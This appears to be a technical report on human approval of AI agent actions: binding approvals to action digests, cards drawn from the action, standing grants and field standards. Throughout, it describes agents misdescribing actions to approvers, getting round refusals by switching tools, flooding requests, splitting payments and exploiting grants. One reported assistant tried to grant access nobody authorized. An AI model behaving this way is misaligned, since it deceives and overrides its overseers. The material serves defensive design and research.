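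Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area so the user can review them all together before they take effect. Prompts appear only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because a read can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed it in eight, leaving the other three for the user to catch in the final review.

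The same approach extends to payments and access:

| Action | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Edit a draft or a program file | Nobody beforehand; a person reviews all the changes at the end |
| Routine, with limited effects elsewhere | Install an approved software package | An automated reviewer, which passes unclear cases to a person |
| A long task | Reconcile a month of invoices | A person approves the plan, then each irreversible step |
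| Hard or impossible to undo | Pay a new account, send customer records, grant an administrator role | A person, every time, on a full screen |
| Never acceptable | Send passwords outside the company | Software refuses |

Unclear cases need a person's review because blocking them all also stops legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues tested software that blocked any action that broke the user's restriction or that it couldn't assess. With one agent, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. But when the software had incomplete records of what the agent had done, the completion rate for legitimate tasks dropped to 76.7 percent. The researchers suggest showing unclear cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing.

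Passing a case to a person isn't a safeguard by itself, as the approvals in Yan's second group show. The screen should ask about what only the user knows. For example, "Did you mean to delete the copies your colleagues use as well?" is easier to answer correctly than a line of code with Approve and Deny buttons beneath it.

A refusal has to cover more than one command. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that couldn't read or delete a file with one tool but did it with another. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing a single action or the whole approach. A screen could offer "Not this command" and "Don't do this by any method", with the second as the default for anything irreversible.

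## Building the screen from the action itself and executing only what was approved

Even a careful approver will allow a harmful action if the screen describes a harmless one. Researchers have shown that when an AI agent writes the approval text, the text can misdescribe the action. The defence is to have trusted software build the screen from the action instead of relying on the agent's description. Once the person approves, the software runs only that action.

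### Four conditions for consent integrity

Weng calls this goal consent integrity. Its four conditions are truthful rendering from the action itself, completeness (which Weng calls faithfulness), a trusted path, and binding.

Weng says that a complete screen must show whether the action sends data out and where to, runs code from the internet, reads passwords or keys, permanently destroys something, gains extra privileges, or writes outside the agent's assigned folder. It must show these facts even if the command disguises them.

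Clear signing on a hardware wallet solves an easier version of this problem, because the wallet decodes data in a known format into fields such as the recipient and the amount. An agent's action may be a computer command whose effect depends on other files and programs. An attacker who controls the agent can also write the command in whatever form is hardest to read.

The conditions also depend on the agent having no way around the approval system. If it can reach the mail server directly, even an accurate approval screen for sending email gives no protection. Weng assumes that such routes are closed and that a trusted path exists, and the prototype implements only the analysis, the description and the binding. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for controlling agents, addresses these routes with its first guarantee, that every operation with outside effects must pass through one boundary.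 If the boundary breaks down, the action doesn't run (it "fails closed"). Whoever installs such a system still has to close the other routes, and the agents that Zhong and colleagues describe often found one by switching tools.

### Commands that software cannot read

The command "python3 deploy.py" runs a script. Showing the full command would technically count as truthful rendering, but everything the approver needs to know is inside the file. Weng's prototype therefore analyzes the script's contents as well as the command. It also records where files came from, so a script that the agent downloaded earlier appears on the screen as code from the internet.

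This approach can't explain every action, because a script can start a compiled program, and no software can work out in advance what every possible program will do. Weng therefore settles for a weaker version of completeness. The screen must never make a dangerous action look safe. It must show every danger the software can identify and label an action "uninspectable" if the software can't classify it.

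Weng measured the drawbacks of this rule on two public collections compiled by others. GTFOBins lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages gives examples of normal use.

| Result | 1,330 known abuses | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| The screen states a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| The screen marks the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| The command passes without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

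The uninspectable mark was more common on ordinary commands than on abuses, so in these collections it is not evidence of danger. Warnings that stated a specific danger were about 3.4 times as common among the abuses, which makes them useful. An approver who sees the uninspectable mark on nearly nine commands in ten will soon ignore it, and will probably start to ignore the specific warnings too.

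The 87 percent probably overstates the problem in daily work. The ordinary commands cover 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, while a programmer uses a few familiar ones all day. Most of the marks appeared only because the tool was missing from the prototype's trust list, whose tools can run without a prompt if nothing looks dangerous. But all 133 abuses that passed silently used tools on that list. Lengthening the list reduces prompts but lets more abuses through, and Weng doubts that software which only inspects commands as they leave the agent can avoid this trade-off.

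An earlier version of the prototype caught every abuse in Weng's own test cases but missed common abuses outside them, so a buyer should ask who wrote the test cases used to measure a vendor's detection rate.

For most companies, the practical solution is to give agents narrow tools instead of general commands. An agent that handles invoices can work without a command line, using perhaps a dozen tools such as "send email" and "pay supplier", each with a fixed list of fields. Software can fully interpret a request to one of these tools, except for the meaning of any free text or attachment.

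### An email from request to execution

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design on this principle. Its central component is a gateway, a program on a separate computer that carries out actions for the agent. The gateway holds the credentials for mail, payments and files, so the agent can only request actions.

Their email to the user's boss, with its added blind copy to an outside address, goes through these steps:

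1. The agent sends the gateway the recipients, subject and text of the email. It can add an explanation.
2. The gateway rewrites the request in a standard form and leaves out the explanation. It refuses the request if it contains a field the email tool doesn't have.
3. It computes the action digest, a short fingerprint of the standard form.
4. A set of rules decides whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask the user. If the gateway needs to ask, it stores the action and gives the agent only a reference number.
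5. The user opens the approval page on their own phone. The page comes directly from the gateway and shows a card drawn from the stored action.
6. If the user approves, the passkey on the phone signs the digest.
7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and sends the stored email.

The standard form matters because software can write one email in many ways. It can put the subject before the recipient or after it, and type an address in capitals or small letters. The gateway fixes the order and the spelling so that the same action always gives the same text. If s is that text, the digest is

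h = H(s)

where H is SHA-256, a public calculation that turns a text of any length into 64 letters and digits. Changing one character of s gives a completely different h, and nobody has found two texts with the same result.

The phone signs a second value, built from the digest:

c = H(h, i, n, g)

Here i is the reference number, n is a random number used once, and g is the digest of a standing grant, if the user has agreed to one. This calculation ties the approval to every detail of the action, whereas dynamic linking ties it to the amount and payee of a payment. If the agent later submits a different recipient, the digest no longer matches and the gateway refuses the action.

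The blind copy looks very different on the two kinds of screen:

| | The agent's description | The card drawn from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The boss | The boss and the outside address, both in the title |
| Warning | None | "2 recipients/payees", with both addresses |
| Blind copy | Not mentioned | A separate field with the full address |
| Agent's explanation | The whole description | A box at the bottom, marked untrusted |

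One of the 15 language models that approved the description explained that "The action matches the user's request exactly", a fair reading of what it saw. The same model refused the card because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

### Single use, expiry and changed circumstances

An approval for one €500 payment must not be usable twice. The gateway changes the approval's status from "approved" to "used" in a single step that nothing can interrupt, so two requests arriving together can't both succeed. The stored action also has an expiry time, which stops an attacker from collecting approvals and using them hours later.

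Lecture slides from UT Austin show a simple version with a digest, a single-use random number and a 15-minute limit. They also add a check that a digest can't provide. In their example, a person reviews an action on a course website while a quiz is unpublished and no student has attempted it. Just before the action runs, the software confirms that both facts still hold. If either has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

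Payments need the same check. A supplier might call ten minutes after the approval to report that someone has hacked its mailbox. Binding guarantees that the order is still the one that was approved, but not that paying it is still a good idea. The system should store the facts that made the approval reasonable, such as "this account is confirmed", and check them again before the money moves.

Developers can also put the comparison in the wrong place. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for an extension to a web publishing system, describes software with two approval screens. Only one sent back a digest of the step the person had reviewed, so the other couldn't detect that the step had changed. Under TYPO3's fix, both screens pass the digest along and a single component makes the comparison just before execution, so developers who later add a third screen can't leave out the check.

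The same record describes a second fault. If the software failed to save an approval, it logged a warning and ran the action anyway, so a destructive step could run without any trace of who had allowed it. The system should refuse to run an action if it can't save the approval.

Such gaps are common: four of the eight approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues could measure failed on binding.

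### Rules for drawing the card

Drawing the card from the action doesn't make it readable or safe, because the agent still chose the values in the action. A file name or a payment reference can contain misleading text. Kodathala and colleagues follow six rules, which apply to any screen that displays text from a requester:

1. Show each value's type and put text in quotation marks. Two different actions must never produce the same card.
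2. Make invisible characters visible and collapse long blank stretches. If a value is too long for the card, shorten it, add a warning and let the approver expand it.
3. Keep names chosen by the agent in their own section. The agent must not be able to create a field that looks like one of the card's own labels, such as "Verified by".
4. List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title, and check whether each recipient is new.
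5. Flag any command that carries its own program code.
6. Fold away the agent's explanation and label it untrusted.

The fourth rule needs an addition for long lists. If an email goes to 40 colleagues and one stranger, a title listing all 41 addresses hides the stranger as effectively as leaving that address out. The title should show new recipients first and group the familiar ones under a count.

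Even with these rules, the card can still omit information the approver needs. In the auditor case, it would correctly show report.csv and the recipient, but not that the file contained raw invoice rows. The reference design describes the pending action but doesn't record where its contents came from. Weng's prototype tracks where files came from, but it checks for code from the internet rather than confidential data.

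### Results with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials with programs standing in for different kinds of approver, and tested no people. They also used 609 test cases from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, each pairing a user task with an attack.

The researchers tried four kinds of change after approval, including swapping the details of the action and using one approval twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the agent's session, but none succeeded against the reference design, which binds each approval to a specific action. This is almost true by definition, since the gateway won't run an action whose digest differs from the approved one.

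The card's effect depends much more on the approver. In the AgentDojo cases, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while requesting the attacker's action. When a simulated approver compared the screen with the task, attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time if the screen showed the agent's description and 3 percent if it showed the card. The attacks that still succeeded with the card were actions the rules allowed without asking for approval, such as opening a web page.

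Another simulated approver believes the agent's text whenever the screen shows any. Attacks against this approver succeeded 54 percent of the time on both screens, because the card still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5 percent. That is a good reason to leave it off the card for irreversible actions, even though an honest explanation can help the user.

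The 3 percent is close to the best any card could achieve, because the first approver is given the exact correct action and never overlooks a difference, which makes it better than any person. Kodathala and colleagues also built an imperfect approver that reads only the main fields and misses some differences, such as one in five changes to the part of an email address before the @ sign. In the scripted trials, a false description fooled this approver every time, and the card reduced that to 10 percent. But the miss rates are guesses, so the 10 percent is partly a guess too.

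In the closest experiment with people, by Hossain and colleagues, adding the exact details to a short description lowered approvals of harmful requests by only about 12 percentage points. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and the volunteers weren't facing the same false descriptions. Still, a designer should expect people to gain much less from the card than the first simulated approver did.

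Kodathala and colleagues also tested a screen that showed only the payee and the amount, the two fields Article 5 requires for payments. With an honest agent description and the less perfect approver, 20 percent of attacks in the AgentDojo cases got through, compared with 6 percent for the full card. These fields describe a bank transfer fairly well, but they leave out the subject, text and extra recipients of an email.

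The card didn't interfere with ordinary work in these simulations. The design completed all 97 harmless tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task.

### Language models reading the card

Some agent products already use a language model to review actions, so the results for models matter in their own right. The 15 models came from nine companies, and each judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests on different versions of the screen.

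| | Agent's description | Card drawn from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Range across models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model did better with the card than with the description. All of them caught an unrequested recipient on the card, but none caught it from the description, which didn't mention the recipient. They did worst when the attacker replaced a value with a plausible alternative in plain view, though they still refused 88 percent of these attacks.

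Of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, 88 came from how the researchers built the test. They had used placeholder text for message bodies, the card displayed it, and the models objected that the email contained a placeholder instead of the report. Without these refusals, the false refusal rate would be about 2 percent. A real card could cause the same kind of error if it shows an attachment as a code or a temporary file name, so it should display contents in the form the user expects to see.

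The agent's explanation badly misled the trusting simulated approver but hardly affected the models. Removing it from the card changed at most 2 of 34 paired decisions for any model. However, the explanations in this test weren't tailored to each model, and an attacker who knows how a reviewer works can write one to suit it. Removing the explanations is therefore still the safer choice, and Anthropic removes them from its own classifier's input.

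The researchers who designed the card also wrote the only 34 requests it was tested on. Weng's prototype performed perfectly on its author's test cases but worse on other people's, so the card's 98 percent could also fall under independent testing. The gap between 30 and 98 percent is too wide for that to erase the card's advantage.

### What a second device adds

In the reference design, the user approves on a phone. Kodathala and colleagues compared this with showing the same card on the agent's own computer, where the user clicked to confirm. The results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing grants.

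A phone can still protect the user if malware controls the computer. The malware can alter the card or press the button on the computer, but it can't easily do either on the phone. None of the attacks took over the computer's display, so the phone had no chance to help.

The phone's signature also serves as evidence. Anyone with the user's public key can later check, without trusting the company's records, that the user's passkey signed this exact digest. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft rather than an adopted internet standard, distinguishes this kind of evidence from proof that a computer is trustworthy, which doesn't establish that a named person authorized an action.

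But the signature doesn't prove that the user saw the right card, because a phone doesn't display what its passkey signs. Kodathala and colleagues modelled the design in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. It confirmed that an action runs only if the person approved it, under three assumptions:

- The person decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
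- Only the owner can register the first passkey for an account.
- The approval page shows the card that belongs to the signature it requests.

When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The second assumption deserves the most attention from companies because criminals already trick employees into registering passkeys for them. In the reference design, users need a one-time code, sent through a separate channel, to register their first passkey.

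A second device is probably worth the inconvenience for large payments and administrator roles, where malware on the computer would do serious damage and somebody may later dispute the approval. A trusted window on the same computer is enough for deleting a draft.

### Standing grants

Someone who approves five similar payments in an afternoon will want to approve them all at once. The card in the reference design has a box for this, labelled "allow similar", which creates a standing grant.

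The gateway writes the grant, so the agent can't word it more broadly than the user intended. Amounts can vary up to a limit and free text up to a certain length, but every other detail stays fixed at its approved value. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. The grant covers one tool in one session and has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time. The user's passkey signs these limits together with the action.

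Suppose a user lets an agent pay a courier up to €50 at a time, five times, with a total limit of €200. If u is the number of uses, a the limit per payment and T the total limit, the most the grant can cost is

min(u × a, T) = min(5 × €50, €200) = €200

The card should show that €200 next to the box, because a person can judge a maximum loss more easily than three separate limits. Free text has no such figure. A grant to email one colleague with any message would let the agent send that colleague anything that fits, and the Tamarin proof doesn't cover text that a grant leaves open.

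Kodathala and colleagues tested an attack that tried to use a grant, created when an approver clicks "allow similar", for a new recipient. For the approver that reads the main fields, the grant reduced the attack's success rate from 20 percent to zero, because software checks that the recipient exactly matches the grant and the approver no longer had to notice a changed address. For a careless approver, which approves 30 percent of requests without reading them, the success rate rose from 30 to 70 percent, because one careless click on "allow similar" also approved the later uses.

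Each of these figures comes from only 20 trials, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The direction makes sense, however, because a grant reliably repeats the original decision, whether it was good or bad. A system could require a short delay, or a second confirmation of the maximum loss, before it creates a grant.

Grants and automatic approvals also need a shared limit, or an agent can split a large payment into small ones that nobody has to approve. By default, the reference design counts every action an agent takes for a user except reading. After five actions or $200 within ten minutes, it requires a new approval, even if a grant covers the action. Splitting a payment succeeded in every simulated trial without this limit and in none with it.

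### Floods of requests

An attacker who controls an agent can keep sending approval requests until the user gives in, as attackers already do with sign-in prompts. The reference design allows one pending request per session and three per user. It accepts up to six calls per minute from a session, merges repeated requests and locks the agent out after three refusals.

Against the simulated approver that misses some differences, floods succeeded every time with these limits off and 45 to 60 percent of the time with them on. The limits help so little because even a few attempts give an attacker a good chance of getting one approval, as happens when an attacker sends sign-in prompts to many employees. If an approver misses one harmful request in five, an attack with three chances has a success rate of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Locking the agent out after the first refusal would reduce this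 to 20 percent, but it would also stop an agent that is working properly, even if the user only wanted a different subject line. A reasonable compromise is to offer two ways to refuse: "Change this", which lets the agent try again, and "I didn't ask for this", which stops it until someone has investigated.

Asking less often has a similar trade-off. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the approver more likely to allow the next one. In the middle version of the model, attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 62 percent when it never asked. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31 percent, but most of the successful attacks then used actions the system no longer asked about. The ranking of these policies changed with how quickly approvers were assumed to tire, so a company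 can't use these figures to decide how often to ask.

### Microsoft's action-bound approval design

A company doesn't have to build all of this itself. In April, Microsoft (2026) introduced a free toolkit for controlling agents, with approval workflows that can require several people to agree. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the project accepted its design for binding approvals to actions, described in architecture decision record (ADR) 0030, on 11 June 2026. In Microsoft's index of these records, *Architecture Decision Records*, "accepted" means that the design is in the software.

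Kodathala and colleagues tested the ADR 0030 software and rated it the strongest of the designs they hadn't written themselves. They acknowledge that their own gateway uses essentially the same digest, single-use approval and tamper-evident log. The two differ mainly in what they leave to other software:

| | Reference design | ADR 0030 |
|---|---|---|
| What an approval covers | Every detail of the action | Every detail of the action |
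| How often it works | Once | Once |
| Who draws the card | The gateway, from the stored action | The company's own software |
| Where the person answers | On their own phone | The company decides |
| Signature from the approver | Yes, with a passkey | No |
| Protection against floods | Built in | The company must add it |

The third row is the most likely to cause trouble. A company that installs the toolkit gets reliable binding but has to write the card itself. If its developers put the agent's description on the screen and that description is false, the approver agrees to the false description, and the digest then ensures that the real action runs unchanged. Requiring three approvers wouldn't help much, because all three would read the same false text.

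Flood protection needs similar attention. In the test, the software accepted 50 pending requests, which is consistent with ADR 0030, which doesn't claim to limit them.

The test also revealed a small fault in how the software writes decimal numbers. For three of five sample numbers, a checking program in another programming language would compute a different digest. The mismatch inconveniences users by blocking a valid approval, but it does not let a false one through. For payments, developers can avoid it by storing €48.20 as 4,820 cents.

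ADR 0030 doesn't accept a language model's output as human approval. This is sensible even though the models did so well on the card, because an attacker can test a popular model in private until something gets past it. A company can still have a model check requests before the human approver sees them, as long as it can only refuse them or add warnings. Its mistakes will block some harmless requests and cause short delays, but an attacker who fools it still has to get past the person.

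## A standard set of fields for actions started by AI

Most companies that build products around AI agents have to write their own approval cards, including those that install Microsoft's toolkit. A shared list of fields would make them less likely to leave out the same facts. People who use several agents would also need to learn only one kind of card.

### Standards work in late 2026

NIST and the FIDO Alliance, two of the bodies most likely to publish a standard list of fields, were still at an earlier stage in autumn 2026. NIST asked for comments on agents in February and received about 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity program, told a conference that the institute is first looking for baseline requirements. These include how to tell agents from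 people and how to establish what someone has delegated to an agent. He also warned of consent exhaustion, another name for approval fatigue.

In April, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced a working group on how agents authenticate and work on specifications for purchases by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). It is starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. One of the problems listed on its overview page, *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, is the lack of a consistent way to verify what a user intended. In September, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still calling for the industry to establish open standards.

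Other projects cover related problems. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, has drafts on how an agent is notified that a payment above some threshold needs approval and how it tracks the pending request. The IETF draft on authorization receipts specifies evidence that a person approved one exact action. EMVCo, which maintains the standards for chip cards, is developing a framework for letting the parties to a card payment see what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, 2026) describes that framework as a basis for possible specifications.

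These projects cover how systems identify an agent, pass on an approval or prove it later. A designer could follow them closely and still describe the action on the approval screen in one vague sentence.

### What existing formats carry

Four existing formats can carry a request for approval from one system to another. They differ most in who writes the text the approver reads.

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), published in 2023 as RFC 9396, extends OAuth, the standard behind app-permission screens. It lets an app send a structured description of what it wants to do instead of asking for a broad permission such as "payments". The standard's payment example contains an amount, the payee's name, an account number and a reference. The app fills in all four, but the bank can show the same amount and account number on its approval screen that it will later enforce, which makes those two fields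 system-derived. The name and reference remain the app's claims until somebody checks them.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, lets a person approve a request on a different device from the one where it started. The requesting application can write a binding message, a short text meant to appear on both devices so that the person can see that they are handling the same request. This method depends on people comparing the two texts, which they often don't do, and an agent working overnight may have no first screen on which to show the message.

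Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a product that uses both standards. RAR limits what a shopping agent may do, and CIBA sends the customer's phone a request showing an airline, the flight times and the total. This is safe if the airline's system supplies those details. If the agent writes them into a message, a compromised agent can describe one flight and book another.

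Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in 2025, uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user has allowed. A mandate can bind a payment to the payee's identifier while the approval card shows only a name that the merchant chose. The money then can't go to a different identifier, but the approver can't distinguish between two merchants that both call themselves "City Travel". The FIDO Alliance describes Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent as combining the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Such a record would help settle a dispute about a purchase if the consumer saw the right details when approving it.

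The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets a tool's server send the user a message and a simple form, and the user accepts, declines or cancels. Because the server writes the message, the requests for a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 could be identical.

| Format | What it carries | Who writes it | What the screen must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR | Structured details of the action | The requesting app | A check on names, and plain labels |
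| CIBA binding message | One short text | The requesting application | The details of the action, from a trusted system |
| AP2 mandate | Signed limits or terms of a purchase | Shopping software and the merchant, for the user to approve | The payee's verified name beside the identifier |
| Elicitation | A message and a form | The tool's server | Everything about the action |

RAR is the best starting point for a standard card because it keeps each fact in a separate field. Software can then check each fact individually, which it can't reliably do when the facts are combined in a sentence.

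### What agent products show now

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working. Their prompts ranged from a bare question to a summary with details underneath:

| What the user sees | Examples | The difficulty for the approver |
|---|---|---|
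| "Allow this action?" with no context | ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default | The user has to guess |
| The command itself | Claude Code by default | Only technical users can judge it |
| The command and why it is risky | Gemini CLI when expanding permissions | The user's own restriction may be missing |
| The old and new text of a file | Claude Code for file edits, Devin for code reviews | It works for files, but not for payments or permissions |
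| A summary that opens to show more | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | The user must know when to open it |

The middle column comes from Wang and colleagues, and the difficulties in the last three rows are a matter of judgment. Wang and colleagues found that prompts for file changes and whole plans showed the most information, while prompts for single commands, which were far more common, showed the least. None of the 21 products let users mark data sources as trusted or untrusted.

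Wang and colleagues worked from documentation and public reports, and some of the products have changed since April. Claude Code, for example, now sends most actions to a classifier by default. The survey also doesn't measure which prompts lead to better decisions.

Poor records add to the problem of approval prompts that show too little information. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. In a dispute, the company may be unable to prove what the person agreed to.

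### The twelve fields

The table below proposes a common set of fields. "Experiment" in the last column means a study tested the field, usually together with others. "Rule" means the field comes from payment law or established practice for granting access, and "judgment" means the argument for the field rests on known failures.

| Field | Source | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect, in a fixed verb | System-derived | A harmless summary of a harmful action | Experiment with language models; judgment for the fixed verb |
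| 2. Every target, with identifier and verification status | System-derived; the status is independently verified | A hidden recipient or a thief's account | Payment rule; experiment with language models |
| 3. Amount or scope, and duration | System-derived | An altered amount or an excessive role | Payment and access rules |
| 4. Exact content or data leaving | System-derived | Confidential data in a permitted message | Experiment with people, as part of the exact details |
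| 5. Whether it can be undone | System-derived, from a list that staff maintain | A permanent deletion that looks like an edit | Judgment |
| 6. The user's instruction, verbatim | System-derived, from the recorded conversation | An action that goes beyond the request | Experiment with people, together with a full log |
| 7. Which agent, for whom, and what triggered it | System-derived, apart from claims about the trigger | An agent following a stranger's orders | Access rule; judgment for the trigger |
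| 8. Origin of the data, and combined effect with earlier steps | System-derived, from a log the agent can't edit | A permitted action that completes a forbidden task | Experiment with people, uncertain result |
| 9. What is new or changed | System-derived, from past actions | A replaced account number or a first-time role | Payment and access practice |
| 10. What could not be inspected | System-derived | A gap that looks like an all-clear | Judgment |
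| 11. Expiry and action digest | System-derived | An old approval, or one used for a different action | Payment rule; attack tests |
| 12. The agent's explanation, last and labelled unverified | Requester-supplied | A claim that looks like a fact | Simulation; judgment |

No experiment has tested all twelve fields together. The evidence is strongest for building the card from the action, which supplies the first four fields, and weaker for each individual field.

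### Filling in the fields

The first field should use a short list of verbs, such as Send, Pay, Delete, Share, Grant, Publish and Run. An agent could describe an upload as "syncing" or a deletion as "tidying up", but the software would always show "Send" or "Delete". The company that uses a tool should choose its verb, because the tool's maker has the same opportunity to mislead as a developer who labels their own cryptocurrency contract. General computer commands don't fit the list well. For those, the software should show "Run a program" followed by any dangers it can identify, because a more specific verb may be wrong.

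For the fifth field, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends green for actions that are easy to undo, yellow for those that are hard to undo and red for irreversible ones. A color alone is risky because many actions are reversible only for a while. A user can withdraw a shared link, but not copies that people have already downloaded. The approver learns more from "You can stop sharing later; copies will remain" than from a yellow dot. The software can show such facts only for tools the company has studied, and should show "Not known" for any other tool.

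#### Who started the action

The seventh field keeps an agent's actions from being mistaken for those of the person it works for. Help Net Security notes that when an agent signs in with a customer's password and one-time code, nothing in the session records that an agent was involved. An approver who sees only the customer's name may assume that the customer chose every detail.

An attacker can also fake the name of the person giving orders. Kodathala and colleagues retell another case from *Agents of Chaos*, an exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. Someone changed their Discord display name to match the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory and settings, and handed over administrative access. The card should therefore identify people primarily by their account, show how the system verified them, and make the display name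 secondary.

An agent can also start an action on its own, without an attacker prompting it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, describes a test of an assistant that filed access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly, although nobody had told it to.

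Software usually can't determine which sentence caused an agent to act, but it can record what the agent read. The card should therefore show something like "Since your last message, this agent has read one email from an unknown sender". This warns the approver about a possible prompt injection without claiming to have found one.

#### Unknown fields and digests

Several of these fields can't always be filled. A blank row could mean there is no risk, the software didn't look, or the field doesn't apply, so the card needs different wording for each case. "No data leaves the company" should appear only after a check, and "Not checked" should appear when the check failed or didn't happen.

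Hossain and colleagues built this distinction into the software behind their approval screen. The software first checks whether its record of the agent's work is complete enough to judge the action. If it isn't, the software returns "unknown", even if nothing in the record looks wrong. If it is, the software compares the action with the user's restriction and returns "violation" or "allowed". A card that followed this rule would never present missing evidence as reassurance. But it could show "unknown" so often that people stop reading it, as would probably happen with Weng's mark for uninspectable commands. If an important field is usually unknown for some tool, the company should restrict the tool instead of adding the same warning to every card.

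The card can keep the action digest under "Details" for whoever investigates a dispute, because nobody can judge a payment from 64 letters and digits. It should show when the request expires and what happens then. A small open project, limecloud's *Approval Request*, requires every request to name a safe default on expiry, and for anything irreversible the safe default is to do nothing.

### Private data on the card

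The fourth field conflicts with privacy. An approver who must see exactly what leaves the company may have to read a colleague's medical note or salary. A card on a phone can also appear on the lock screen, where anyone nearby can read it.

Revealing the contents in stages is a better compromise than leaving them off altogether, which would bring back the blind approval that the card is meant to prevent. The notification shows only that an agent is waiting for an answer. After the person unlocks the phone, the card shows a description that trusted software produced, such as "1 spreadsheet, 214 rows, including names and salaries". The person can then open the file if they are allowed to read it.

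Someone without that permission shouldn't approve the contents. An IT administrator may know whether an outside address is safe, but only the personnel department can judge whether the salaries should go there. The system should send each question to the right person. It should also limit how long it keeps the cards, since an archive of everything people approved would be valuable to a thief.

### What the user asked for

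The sixth field gives the approver something to compare the action with. Michael and Roesner illustrate why a product's general rules can't do this. Suppose an agent may send passport details only to recognized airlines. That rule would block a user who books through a specialist travel service, and it would allow sharing for a user who never wants to share a passport at all. Seeing their own words beside the proposed action would serve both users better.

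Hossain and colleagues found that without the user's restriction, their software caught 30 of 80 violations that required knowledge of earlier steps, down from 69 with it. False alarms on harmless cases rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. A general warning that an action looks sensitive is a poor substitute for the restriction. The study tested software, but a person who has forgotten the restriction faces the same difficulty.

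Quoting the instruction is easy when the user has written only one sentence. In a conversation of 60 messages, a restriction such as "summary totals only" might be in the third, and an agent that chooses which message to quote can leave it out and still quote the user accurately. The agent therefore must not choose the quotation. A simple method is to have the user confirm a short list of limits before the work starts and show those limits on every later card. If the user changes a limit, the card should show both versions and their times.

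Some instructions are too vague to establish what the user authorized. Wang and colleagues give the example of "read the file and follow its instructions", which seems to authorize whatever an attacker has put in the file. They also point out that "fix this bug" leaves it unclear whether many borderline actions are allowed. Showing such an instruction on the card at least reveals that the user never agreed to anything specific. Before requesting approval, the agent should ask a clarifying question, such as whether fixing the bug may include changing the live database.

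### Where the data came from

In the invoice case, where report.csv held raw invoice rows instead of summary totals, the first three fields on the card would look harmless:

| Field | What the card shows |
|---|---|
| Effect | Send an email |
| Target | The auditor, an approved recipient |
| Scope | One file, report.csv |

An approver who opened the file might notice the rows copied from the invoices. They might also see 4,000 lines with some figures and a total, and approve it. The eighth field shows that the file contains the copied rows, so the approver doesn't have to search for them.

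To produce that statement, the system has to log what each step reads and writes. Let L(z) be the set of sources behind a file z. If the agent makes a new file z′ from the files z₁ to zₖ, Hossain and colleagues require that

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

A file made from other files inherits at least all of their sources, so renaming a file or copying it repeatedly doesn't erase its history.

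This rule is cautious, and on its own it would cause false alarms. The agent has to add up the raw invoice rows to produce a legitimate file of totals, so that file has the same source as a file of copied rows. The log must therefore also record the operation the agent performed on the rows, and the card should show "214 invoice rows copied" or "4 totals calculated from 214 invoice rows". Hossain and colleagues' software takes the operation into account when it checks a restriction such as "summary totals only".

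Suppose an agent shares a folder with a supplier on Monday, with the user's approval, and on Tuesday asks to move the payroll file into that folder. "Move a file" sounds like internal housekeeping, but this move would give the supplier access to the payroll. The card should state this as the main effect: "Moving this file will let Nordhafen Pumps read it."

The field depends heavily on complete records. When part of the log was missing, Hossain and colleagues' software caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. It caught 48 without the links between files and their sources, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. Each check took about 24 milliseconds, which is fast enough for practical use, but many companies use tools that don't report everything they do.

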